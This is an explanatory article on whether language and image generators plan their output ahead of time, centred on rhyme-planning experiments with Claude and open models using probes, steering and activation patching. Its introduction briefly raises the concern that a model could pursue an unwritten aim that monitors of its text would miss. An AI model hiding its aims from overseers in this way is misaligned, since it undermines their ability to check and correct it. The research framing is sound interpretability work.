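# Do AI image and text generators know their output in advance? Planning and step-by-step generation

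## What it would mean for a generator to know its output in advance

A generative model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that learns from a large collection of texts, pictures or videos and produces new ones of the same kind. Chatbots and image generators are familiar examples. Distant parts of their output often fit together. For example, the second line of a couplet rhymes with the first, and a bridge that starts at the left edge of a picture reaches the bank on the right. A person who wrote the couplet or drew the bridge would probably have had the end in mind near the beginning, and researchers have asked whether something comparable happens inside the model. If it does, an engineer who can find the ending inside the network before it appears may be able to change it there. The answer also matters for claims that an output served some purpose, which are hard to defend unless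 the purpose, in some form, came before the steps that led to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, raise the safety concern that a model that plans without writing its plan down could pursue an aim that people monitoring its text would miss.

### How generators build an output

Every generator draws a sample from a probability distribution. According to the monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), the network learns to approximate the distribution behind its training examples, so that its samples could pass for training examples. Generators differ in how they turn random numbers into a finished sample.

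An image generator can evidently produce a coherent picture in a single pass, without drafting it first. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator G receives a list of random numbers z and returns a complete image, x = G(z), producing every pixel at once. During training, a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell G's images from real ones, and G improves by learning to fool it. Newer one-step generators also work in a single pass but are trained by other methods. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29 for a single-pass model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Two months later, *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) presented a one-step generator that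 scored better than a held-out set of real photographs on a distance pooled over fourteen image encoders.

Most language models go to the other extreme. An autoregressive model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word (in image models, a patch of the picture), and produces them one after another. It rests on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole sequence into a product, where the bar means "given":

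p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

At each position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampler draws one token, and that token joins the input for the next position. Earlier tokens are never revised. Any probability distribution over sequences can be written exactly as a product of these next-token probabilities, so the order restricts nothing in principle, provided that the network gets each probability right. The early ones are hard to get right because they depend on what could come later.

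To train a diffusion model, a program mixes a clean image x with random noise ε to get z = αx + σε, where α and σ set the proportions, and the network learns to estimate x from z. To generate an image, the program draws pure noise (the initial noise, which a single number called the seed can reproduce) and removes it over many denoising steps. At every step the network estimates the finished picture, but this estimate is an average of possible pictures rather than a preview of the final one. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (Yesiltepe, Berner and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ideal network returns the mean of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy state, weighted by their probability, and that when the noise is heavy, a great many images could have produced it.

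For example, a picture might have a single pixel that is white (+1) or black (−1) with equal probability. The ideal estimate is then tanh(αz/σ²), which runs smoothly from −1 to +1. Early in generation, with α = 0.2, σ² = 0.96 and a noisy value z of 0.1, the estimate is 0.02, a mid-grey that the finished picture can never contain. It is grey because the pixel could still become either white or black. Late in generation, with α = 0.9, σ² = 0.19 and z = 0.8, the estimate exceeds 0.99, which is almost pure white. Yesiltepe and colleagues use the fact that the outcome is still open when they train a faster model to imitate a slow one. Their model takes a noisy state and some extra random numbers, so it can return several different finished images from the same noisy state.

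Diffusion also works on text. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks. In the procedure described in *Targeted Remasking* (2026), the model predicts a token for every blank at once, keeps its most confident predictions up to a quota for that step, blanks out the rest and repeats. The training process would suggest keeping tokens at random, but *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing by confidence often performs much better. A token that survives a step normally stays for good, and *JustOPD* (2026) treats returning to correct one as a separate option. The model can therefore fill in the last word of a sentence before the first.

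Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant that starts from randomly chosen tokens instead of blanks and refines all 256 tokens in a block together, in about 12 passes on average. It then adds the finished block to the context and starts the next one, so it produces blocks in sequence, as an autoregressive model produces tokens.

### Four things that "in advance" can mean

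One way to ask whether a generator knows its output in advance is to ask whether anything still to come can change that output. A GAN's picture is fixed once the program has drawn the random input z, and a language model's reply is fixed once the prompt is complete if the sampler always takes the most probable token. Researchers can test for this without looking inside the network by copying the half-finished state, completing it many times with fresh random draws, and counting how often the ending changes. The point after which some aspect of the output no longer changes is the commitment point for that aspect, and different aspects of one picture may have different commitment points. A fixed ending does not show that the generator represents that ending, just as the result of a throw may be settled when the die leaves the hand even though nothing in the die represents the result.

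A different question is whether an observer could read the ending from the generator's activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. The evidence would be a predictor that succeeds on new cases and beats a sensible baseline. Because the text so far often gives the ending away, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared predictors that had access to a model's activations with predictors that received only the story up to the same point.

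Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on shows how little this second property implies. The simplest program of that sort stores one number, prints it, adds two and repeats. While it is printing 6, an observer who reads the stored number can predict every later output with certainty, including 26, which comes ten places later. Yet the program does not store 26 until the count reaches it, and it does not print 8 in order to reach 26.

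For this reason they reserve the word planning for cases that meet two causal conditions. The first is forward planning, in which the network internally represents a particular token or concept that comes later than the next position, and this representation causes the network to produce it. Evidence for this has to come from intervention, and the results need careful interpretation. If a researcher changes the counting program's stored 6 to 7, every later number becomes odd, so its internal state does cause later output. But the stored number represents only the present item, from which the rest follow. A researcher therefore has to show both that the altered state represents the future item and that altering it changes that item.

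Their second condition, backward planning, is that the same representation must also shape the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned item. Hanna and Ameisen use the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" to show how a model could meet the first condition but not the second. A representation of Austin might be active at the word "Texas", and removing it might stop the model from writing "Austin" two words later. But this would only be forward planning, because the model would still write "is", which it can predict without knowing the capital.

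Researchers disagree about how much the intermediate words must show. Under the definition in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), the researcher finds a feature (a direction or unit in the activations that stands for one recognisable concept) that encodes a future token, suppresses it, and checks whether the next token and at least one other token on the way change. Any change counts, even if the new words suit the original ending just as well. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, called regeneration. It removes the first line of a couplet and the final word of the second, then has the model fill in that word without a rhyme to match. If the model still produces the right rhyme more often than chance, the remaining words must be steering it there. This test is more convincing because it measures whether the intermediate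 words prepare for the ending.

### Weighing an ending without choosing it

None of this yet says when a choice takes place, and a little arithmetic shows that planning and choosing can come apart. A model has written "Someone who handles financial records is". Suppose that the correct continuations are "accountant" with probability 0.5, "bookkeeper" with 0.3 and "clerk" with 0.2, each with its article. The article comes first, and only "accountant" takes "an":

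p(an) = 0.5

p(a) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5

If the sampler draws "an", the noun has to be "accountant". If it draws "a", the noun is "bookkeeper" with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 or "clerk" with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Multiplying these by the 0.5 probability of "a" gives the original probabilities, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

To give "an" a probability of 0.5, the network must take account of the probabilities and opening sounds of all three nouns before any of them appears. It anticipates the nouns without committing to one. Commitment comes afterwards, through random sampling. If "an" is drawn, only one noun is possible, while "a" leaves two.

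A network whose activations had already settled on "accountant" would give "an" a probability near 1 on this prompt. In an autoregressive network, the same text produces the same activations every time, and chance enters only when the sampler draws a token. A model that accurately reproduces the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 therefore cannot have picked its noun before the article. A probability of 0.95 for "an" is weaker evidence, since it might reflect a choice or merely a sentence that nearly always ends in "accountant". An autoregressive model can choose early and still get the proportions right only by writing the noun down first and then composing the sentence around it. Maar and colleagues call this kind of plan explicit, because it is part of the model's output, and call a plan that exists only in activations implicit.

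Other generators make their random choices at other points. An image diffusion model draws its initial noise at the start, and how much that noise determines the final image depends partly on whether the sampler adds fresh noise along the way. A masked diffusion model may fill in the noun first, drawing "accountant" with probability 0.5, and then write "an" with certainty. If it fills both blanks in the same step, the article and noun may not match, because, as Google DeepMind points out, simultaneous choices cannot take account of one another. Here, two independent draws would give "an" with the wrong noun, or "a accountant", half the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5).

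In an experiment on the Qwen-3 family of language models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that raise the probability of "an". Such a feature could be partly active while a feature for "bookkeeper" raises the probability of "a". Arguably, both features would then meet the two causal conditions for planning, even though the noun was still undecided.

### Probes, steering and activation patching

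Researchers who look for an ending inside a network mostly use three techniques. Probes read activations, while steering and activation patching change them.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran language models on 1,000 rhyming couplets and saved the activations at a given position, along with the rhyme word that the model went on to write. They then fitted a linear formula that turns the activations into a probability for each possible word, and tested it on 200 couplets not used in the fitting. A high score means that the activations contain information about the rhyme word in a form that a simple formula can extract. It doesn't show that the model uses this information to write the rhyme, because the probe takes no part in generating the text.

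A network can contain information that it doesn't use, for several reasons. Ma and Rui mention one that matters for rhyme. Attention, the mechanism that carries information between positions in a text, may copy the first line's rhyme word forward by default, even if no later computation uses the copy. Sampling noise is another reason. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains that this noise gives even a direction the network ignores some small correlation with the quantity of interest, and that a probe without regularization, a penalty on large weights, is prone to pick up such directions. The paper proposes setting the penalty by how well the probe's direction works in interventions.

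Experiments have found that probes can recover information a model does not need for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as the tense of the verb, with models whose task did not require it, and probes recovered the property about equally well from both. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke down a truthfulness probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features, then removed groups of these features while the model judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. Removing features that both the probe and the model's answer depended on flipped up to 27 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random features.

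A failed probe is no more reliable as evidence than a successful one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision model that counts objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects influenced the model's answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the object activations, but they had no influence on the answer.

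Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations during generation, or subtracting one, and observing how the output changes. To change a couplet's rhyme from "sick" to "pain", Maar and colleagues average the activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", multiply the difference by 1.5 and add the result at a single token. The model then writes the second line as usual. If the line ends in the new rhyme, the change at that early token influenced a word many tokens later. Steering too strongly can give misleading results. Hanna and Ameisen saw models force the target word into sentences where it made no sense. Steering in a random direction is a useful control, and Jung and colleagues include one.

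Activation patching uses activations that the model itself produced. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the same position in the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. For a couplet whose first line ends in "fright", the copied activation might come from a run on a line with a different rhyme. If the second line then ends with that rhyme, the patched spot carries information that the model uses. Ma and Rui call such a spot a causally active planning site, and use the weaker label "planning-compatible" for spots where only a probe succeeds.

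Hanna and Ameisen used both a probe and a patch to study the same question. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe predicted which of the four most common animals would appear, using the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, reached 0.6 to 0.7. This would have counted as planning by the standard of some earlier work.

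They then replaced all the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a story that had produced a different animal. In every model they patched, the donor story's animal appeared in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and the original animal usually did not change. The patch covered only the last token of the prompt, so it would have missed information about the animal at earlier words, which leaves some room for doubt. Their other observation does not depend on the patch. In a typical continuation, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, and the words before "fox" would suit many animals.

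## Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model writing a children's story loses little by putting off its choice of animal, because the animal can appear almost anywhere. In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the second line has to rhyme and make sense, and a writer who starts that line with no rhyme in mind may find that no word does both. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, handles this problem. They gave it the words "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Always taking the most probable token, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

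Researchers at Anthropic found that important parts of the computation behind "rabbit" happened at the line break, the token between the two lines, before the model had written a word of the second. They had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line one plausible word at a time and choosing a rhyme only at the last position. There, some features would favour words that rhyme with "grab it", others would favour words that suit the subject, and "rabbit" would be chosen because both groups supported it.

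### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

Their evidence came from an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a network takes to produce a particular output. These steps are hard to read from the network itself because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable stand-in. Like most language models, Claude contains attention layers and MLP layers, and the MLP layers process the information at each position in the text. The stand-in replaces the MLP neurons with 30 million features trained to give the same results with only a few active at a time. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

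The stand-in is imperfect, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns from a run of the original model and add a correction wherever the two networks' activations differ. Nobody can interpret the corrections, but they show how much the features leave unexplained. With the attention patterns fixed, a single number can describe one feature's influence on another, and the numbers for all the influences on a feature add up to its input. The researchers can then work backwards from the output, here "rabbit", to see how much each earlier feature contributed. They drop the small contributions and manually group features with related meanings.

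The graph for "rabbit" begins at the end of the first line, where features active on the "it" of "grab it" activate features for rhymes with that sound. These activate features for particular words at the line break, including "rabbit" and "habit". From there, positive connections lead to features at the end of the second line that make the model write "rabbit". Other groups of features promote parts of the word's sound, such as the "ab" it shares with "grab".

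At the line break, the model therefore represented candidate rhymes rather than a settled choice, much as a model can prepare for both "accountant" and "bookkeeper" before it writes "an" or "a". The prompt determined the ending because the sampler always took the most probable token, but the graph suggested that the network also represented that ending before the model wrote the line.

### Changing the word at the line break

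An attribution graph describes the stand-in, so it can only suggest how Haiku itself works. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues changed activations in Haiku. They suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, and injected one by activating it when the prompt had not. They named and grouped the features before measuring any effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

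When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line suited to "habit" instead. They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" together and injected a feature for "green", which they had found while studying a different poem. This made "green" a likely last word, although it does not rhyme with "grab it".

The researchers then made the same change at other tokens in the couplet, one at a time, and it had an effect only at the line break. If the feature simply made the model output "green", the change should have worked best just before the last word, but it did nothing there. Attention seems to pick up the planned word from the line break when the model reaches the end of the line, and the same information placed elsewhere seems not to be used.

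The evidence so far shows only forward planning. To find out whether the planned rhyme also influenced the words leading up to it, Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph, for the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". The same "rabbit" features at the line break activated features that normally precede comparisons, such as phrases beginning "like a", and these promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with a transition suited to "habit".

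This meets Hanna and Ameisen's condition for backward planning. It also gives a fairly literal meaning to the claim that "like" served a purpose. The model wrote "like" partly because the line was going to end in "rabbit", and it wrote something else when the researchers removed that planned ending. This doesn't require the model to be aware of the purpose.

### Twenty-five other poems

The result from one couplet could be luck, so Lindsey and colleagues tested a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the features for "rabbit" and "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. The published examples suggest that each poem received both injections, which would make 50 trials. With that many trials, a 70 percent result is compatible with a true rate between roughly 56 and 81 percent.

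The new lines often lead up to the injected word, which would not happen if the injection changed only the last word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written a line ending in "night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". After a line about boxes of books, the "rabbit" injection produced a line about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

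The examples also show the limits of this steering. Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme the first line called for. Some lines are strained, such as one about a bot named Claude "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the exact word, and the 70 percent may include some near misses.

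The 70 percent figure is how often Haiku followed a word that the researchers put at the line break, not the share of poems that it plans. It shows that the second line usually depends on what is represented there, but not that Haiku places a word there unaided. The researchers found features for words that Haiku had planned unaided in only about half of the poems they investigated. They give two possible explanations. Their stand-in may lack features for some of the words that Haiku plans, so the graph would miss those plans, or Haiku may not always plan.

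If the stand-in is at fault, Haiku could normally plan its couplets. If Haiku plans only sometimes, it must improvise the rest of the time, as the researchers had first expected. The injections and graphs cannot show which explanation is right. An injection succeeds or fails regardless of what the model would have done by itself, and both explanations predict graphs without a planned word.

### Weak points in the 2025 evidence

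Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published case studies, including the rhyme study, come from those successes. They call the cases existence proofs, meaning each shows that a mechanism occurs in some contexts but not how common it is. The carrot couplet is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line, but it can't show that language models generally do so.

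The stand-in network is less of a problem for the rhyme result than for the picture of intermediate steps, where a graph may miss a route that the real network uses or include one that it doesn't. Some of the internal checks can't settle this. When the researchers intervene, they hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the effects they measure before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in what the model finally writes. The evidence from the couplet is mostly of this kind, because "green" at the end of a line is part of Haiku's actual text, even if the stand-in network is inaccurate.

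The strength of the intervention is a more serious concern. Setting a feature to a negative multiple of its value does more than remove it, and may put the network in a state it never enters by itself. Elsewhere in the paper, Lindsey and colleagues made the model give a synonym instead of an antonym. To do so, they had to apply the synonym features at six times their natural activation, a strength they call unnatural, though the change began to work at about four times. That experiment did not involve poems, but it shows that the method sometimes needs strong interventions. Under such an intervention, a network might produce the requested word by a route it doesn't normally use. In the poem experiment, however, the injected word appeared only at the end of the line, the other words changed to fit it, and the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. A crude disturbance would be unlikely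 to produce all of these results.

Anthropic researchers later studied the same couplet with a method that needs no list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in ordinary prose and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. At the line break, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in one description. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added a multiple of the difference to the model's own activation, at the line break only.

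Once the added vector was half as long as the activation itself, which is a large change, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the text was odd, including one line that broke off to explain that it was meant to be humorous. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so part of the effect might come from the steering making that word more likely in general.

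In a more direct test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the entire activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where the 2025 study had located the planning, but changed nothing in Opus 4.6. They suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at another layer or may be spread over several tokens, or that the rebuilt activation may be too inaccurate. The test supports the original finding for Haiku by a second method, and is a reason not to assume that a larger model keeps its plan in the same place.

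Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat this work on Claude. They can test whether other models behave similarly, and results so far differ. Maar and colleagues report evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, but among the models that Ma and Rui patched, only Gemma-3-27B relied on rhyme information at the line break.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, another Anthropic team studied planned rhymes without using the stand-in network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into a ranked list of words that it makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

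At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table, W_U, to get a score for each word in its vocabulary. To build the lens, the researchers ask what would happen at the end of the network if the list at some middle layer changed very slightly. The change would affect the final list at the same position and, through attention, at every later position. The table of all these rates of change is known in mathematics as a Jacobian. The lens uses its average:

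J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_middle(t)

Here h_middle(t) is the list at position t in the middle layer, and h_final(t′) is the list at position t′ in the final layer. The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J, rescale the result, multiply by W_U, and convert the resulting scores into probabilities.

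Suppose that a slight increase in one direction raises the score of "fight" by 0.6 at one position and by nothing at two others. Averaged over the three positions, the effect is 0.2, which still registers even though "fight" does not come next. Averaging over many texts also helps, because in a single text an activation may lead to "fight" through some peculiarity of that sentence. Over a thousand texts these peculiarities tend to cancel out, leaving a general disposition to write "fight".

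The Jacobian lens is suitable for rhymes because it includes later positions. An older technique, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the middle-layer activation, as though the network had already finished. At a line break, the next word is the first word of the new line, which doesn't indicate the rhyme. On a set of poetry prompts, Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens recovered the planned word substantially better than the logit lens. The tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's next word, recovered almost nothing.

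The researchers' couplet begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". This reading alone proves little, since "fight" would be a natural association for any sentence about a soldier. The lens lists the concepts present without showing what role each plays, as the researchers point out.

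They therefore swapped "fight" and "light" inside the model. The lens assigns each word a direction, so the researchers can measure how much of the "fight" and "light" directions an activation contains and swap the two amounts. If the amounts were 3 for "fight" and 0.5 for "light", they would subtract 2.5 units of the "fight" direction and add 2.5 units of the "light" direction, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

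After the swap, the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The change from "coming" to "morning" is more important than the change to "light", which is expected because the intervention strengthens "light" directly. The model chose "morning" because of a rhyme it had not yet written. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, calls the example compelling because the model must also work out which word would naturally come before the planned one.

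The experiment partly answers three objections to the 2025 study. It measures the original network directly, so an inaccurate stand-in cannot have created the result. In its basic form, the swap uses the amounts that the model itself produced, rather than several times as much. The lens also has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, so it no longer overlooks a planned word because a feature is missing, unless the vocabulary splits that word into two or more tokens, in which case the word has no direction of its own.

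The swap is less informative than the 2025 experiments about where the plan is held, because Gurnee and colleagues applied it at every position in the text. Lindsey and colleagues showed that only the line break mattered. The result for "morning" might also involve less planning, since the "light" direction could favour words associated with light in general, whether or not the line was going to end in "light". The 2025 result for "like" is harder to explain this way, because "like" has no special connection with rabbits and is useful mainly for building a comparison that ends in "rabbit".

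The paper describes a single couplet swap. Its larger trials of the same technique used 50 factual questions with an unspoken middle step. For example, if the question asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6. The swap changed the answer as intended in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If couplets are similar, a fair number of swaps would fail, but one success isn't enough to estimate how many. The outside reviewer's team could not reproduce the poetry results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, though the reviewer thought the cause might be a mistake in the attempt or a weaker model.

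A broader experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that the directions found by the lens matter for verse beyond this one example. They removed the ten strongest directions at each position over a range of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5, except those for words the model was about to write. The model then wrote much worse sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5, but classified the sentiment of a text about as well as before. Translation and summarising also got worse, so the decline in the sonnets can't be attributed to rhyme planning specifically.

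The lens would be a good way to find out why Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of their poems, because it could search the other poems for words that the stand-in had no feature for. Gurnee and colleagues used their poetry prompts to compare lenses and did not estimate how often the model plans. About half is therefore still the best available estimate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it may be too low.

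## The rhyme test on open language models

The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme at the line break comes from a closed model, so other researchers have run versions of the test on models that anyone can download. Most of this work covers Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. Three papers from 2026 seem to disagree. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" and find it in models with as few as one billion parameters (1B), the numbers a network learns in training. Ma and Rui patched 14 models and found only one, Gemma-3-27B, that relies on rhyme information at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the larger Qwen-3 models they studied choose a couplet's rhyme early but do little to prepare the rest of the line for it.

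Where the experiments overlap, the measurements mostly agree. In nearly every open model, the second line takes its rhyme from the last word of the first line, and the model can return to that word whenever it needs the sound. The papers disagree on whether this counts as planning, and they test in different ways whether the model prepares for the rhyme in the words before it.

### Changing the rhyme from the first line

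Maar and colleagues collected first lines for ten rhyme families, sets of rhyming words such as "light", "night" and "bright". They used 85 lines per family to calculate steering vectors and 20 to test them. For each of 20 pairs of families, they added a vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, to switch the rhyme from one family to the other. They kept whichever layer and position worked best, and each model then wrote 1,000 second lines per pair. The 23 models ranged from 1B to 32B parameters. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests.

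Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one without steering. The clear exceptions were two of the models weakest at rhyming, the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. In the most capable models, a few example lines, or even a single pair, were enough to calculate a steering vector that worked.

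Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, objects to comparing models in this way. The steering vector has a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying it by 1.5 in every model produces changes of very different sizes. When Jacopin repeated the procedure, steering halved the rate at which Llama 3.2 3B rhymed, from 60 to 30 percent, but raised the rate in Gemma 2 2B by 20 points. These differences are a reason to distrust rankings of models by how well steering works. They matter less for judging whether a given model responds at all, because the vector is a difference between that model's own average activations. Jacopin also applied the vector at a fixed depth, about 80 percent of the way through the network, whereas Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer, which was usually lower for the last word.

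Ma and Rui got a similar result with activation patching. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". Each prompt also supplied the first three words of the second line. After they copied the activation for "fear" into the run on "fright", one completion read "and hoped that someone would appear". Copying an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather almost never produced the other rhyme.

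These results are weaker evidence of planning than they may seem. In the lowest layers, the activation at a word represents little besides the word itself, so replacing "fright" with "fear" there is much like changing the word in the prompt. Four of Ma and Rui's five published examples use the first three layers. A model that computed the rhyme only at the final word would pass the same test, because it would then use "fear" as the word to rhyme with. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as representing properties of a later token at an earlier position. Representing the sound of "fright" meets that definition automatically, because any correct rhyme must share its ending sound.

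### Where the model keeps the rhyme

The line break is a better place to look because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from the first line through attention. Ma and Rui measured how much more accurately a probe could predict the rhyme word from the line break than from the next token. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 for the 1B model to 0.38 for the 27B model, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8B but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

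By this measure, the largest models in all three families hold the rhyme at the line break. Patching gave a different result. The table shows how many of 100 second lines switched to the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position across all layers at once.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
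| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore have rhyme information at the line break that a probe can detect but that the models do not use to produce the rhyme. Editing the activation there would change almost nothing.

Gemma-3-27B is different. When Ma and Rui patched it one layer at a time, a patch at the last word redirected the rhyme in the lower layers, but a patch at the line break did not. Around layer 30 of 62, this reversed. The line-break patch worked best at layer 33, where 63 percent of second lines took the new rhyme. That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates from 40 to 90 percent for individual pairs, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48 to 78 percent. Steering, which Ma and Rui tested on more data, showed the same pattern, with rates of 85 to 95 percent at the line break between layers 30 and 40.

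Ma and Rui then looked for the parts of the network that move the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. An attention layer contains many attention heads, which take information from earlier tokens independently of one another. The researchers ranked the heads by the strength of their attention from the line break to the last word. Patching the top three together did almost nothing, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme in 46 percent of lines. In a stricter version, they changed only the last word, recorded these heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. This produced the new rhyme in 57 percent of lines, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

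Maar and colleagues largely agree. They found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only a few models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B. Maar and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is active at the line break after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, when there is no rhyme left to write. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not respond at line breaks.

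Even Gemma3 27B doesn't depend on the line break alone. Maar and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the line break, the last word of the first line, or both while it wrote the second line. With one blocked, it still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well, though it prepared best with both available. With both blocked, it did badly. The model therefore seems able to get the rhyme from either place.

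Jacopin looked for a plan at the line break in much smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The most direct test used Gemma 2 2B and pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin copied the model's entire state at the line break, in every layer, from one poem to the other and let the model write the fourth line. The first poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected an effect if the copying had changed the rhyme in about 1.4 percent of lines. The copied activations did differ between the poems, so the line break carried some trace of the last word, but that trace had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

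In another experiment, Jacopin steered at the line break with features for particular words. The feature for "around" made Gemma 2 2B open the fourth line with that word in 703 of 720 cases, but it did not redirect the rhyme. One typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the injected word and ends with the rhyme that the poem already called for. In steering experiments, a line that merely repeats an injected word can therefore be mistaken for a successful new rhyme. Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" in these models and does not claim to have refuted it. The feature-based tests could miss a plan in some other form, and the patching test covers only one small model.

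### Whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it

Maar and colleagues' regeneration test checks whether the rest of the line leads up to the rhyme, which the patching results don't show. For example, a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". The researchers then gave the model only "And stood for years, enduring every" and checked how often it wrote an "-ick" word. All 23 models produced the original rhyme family more often than chance.

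Steered lines passed the test about as often as unsteered ones. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B would normally write "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", and "bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light".

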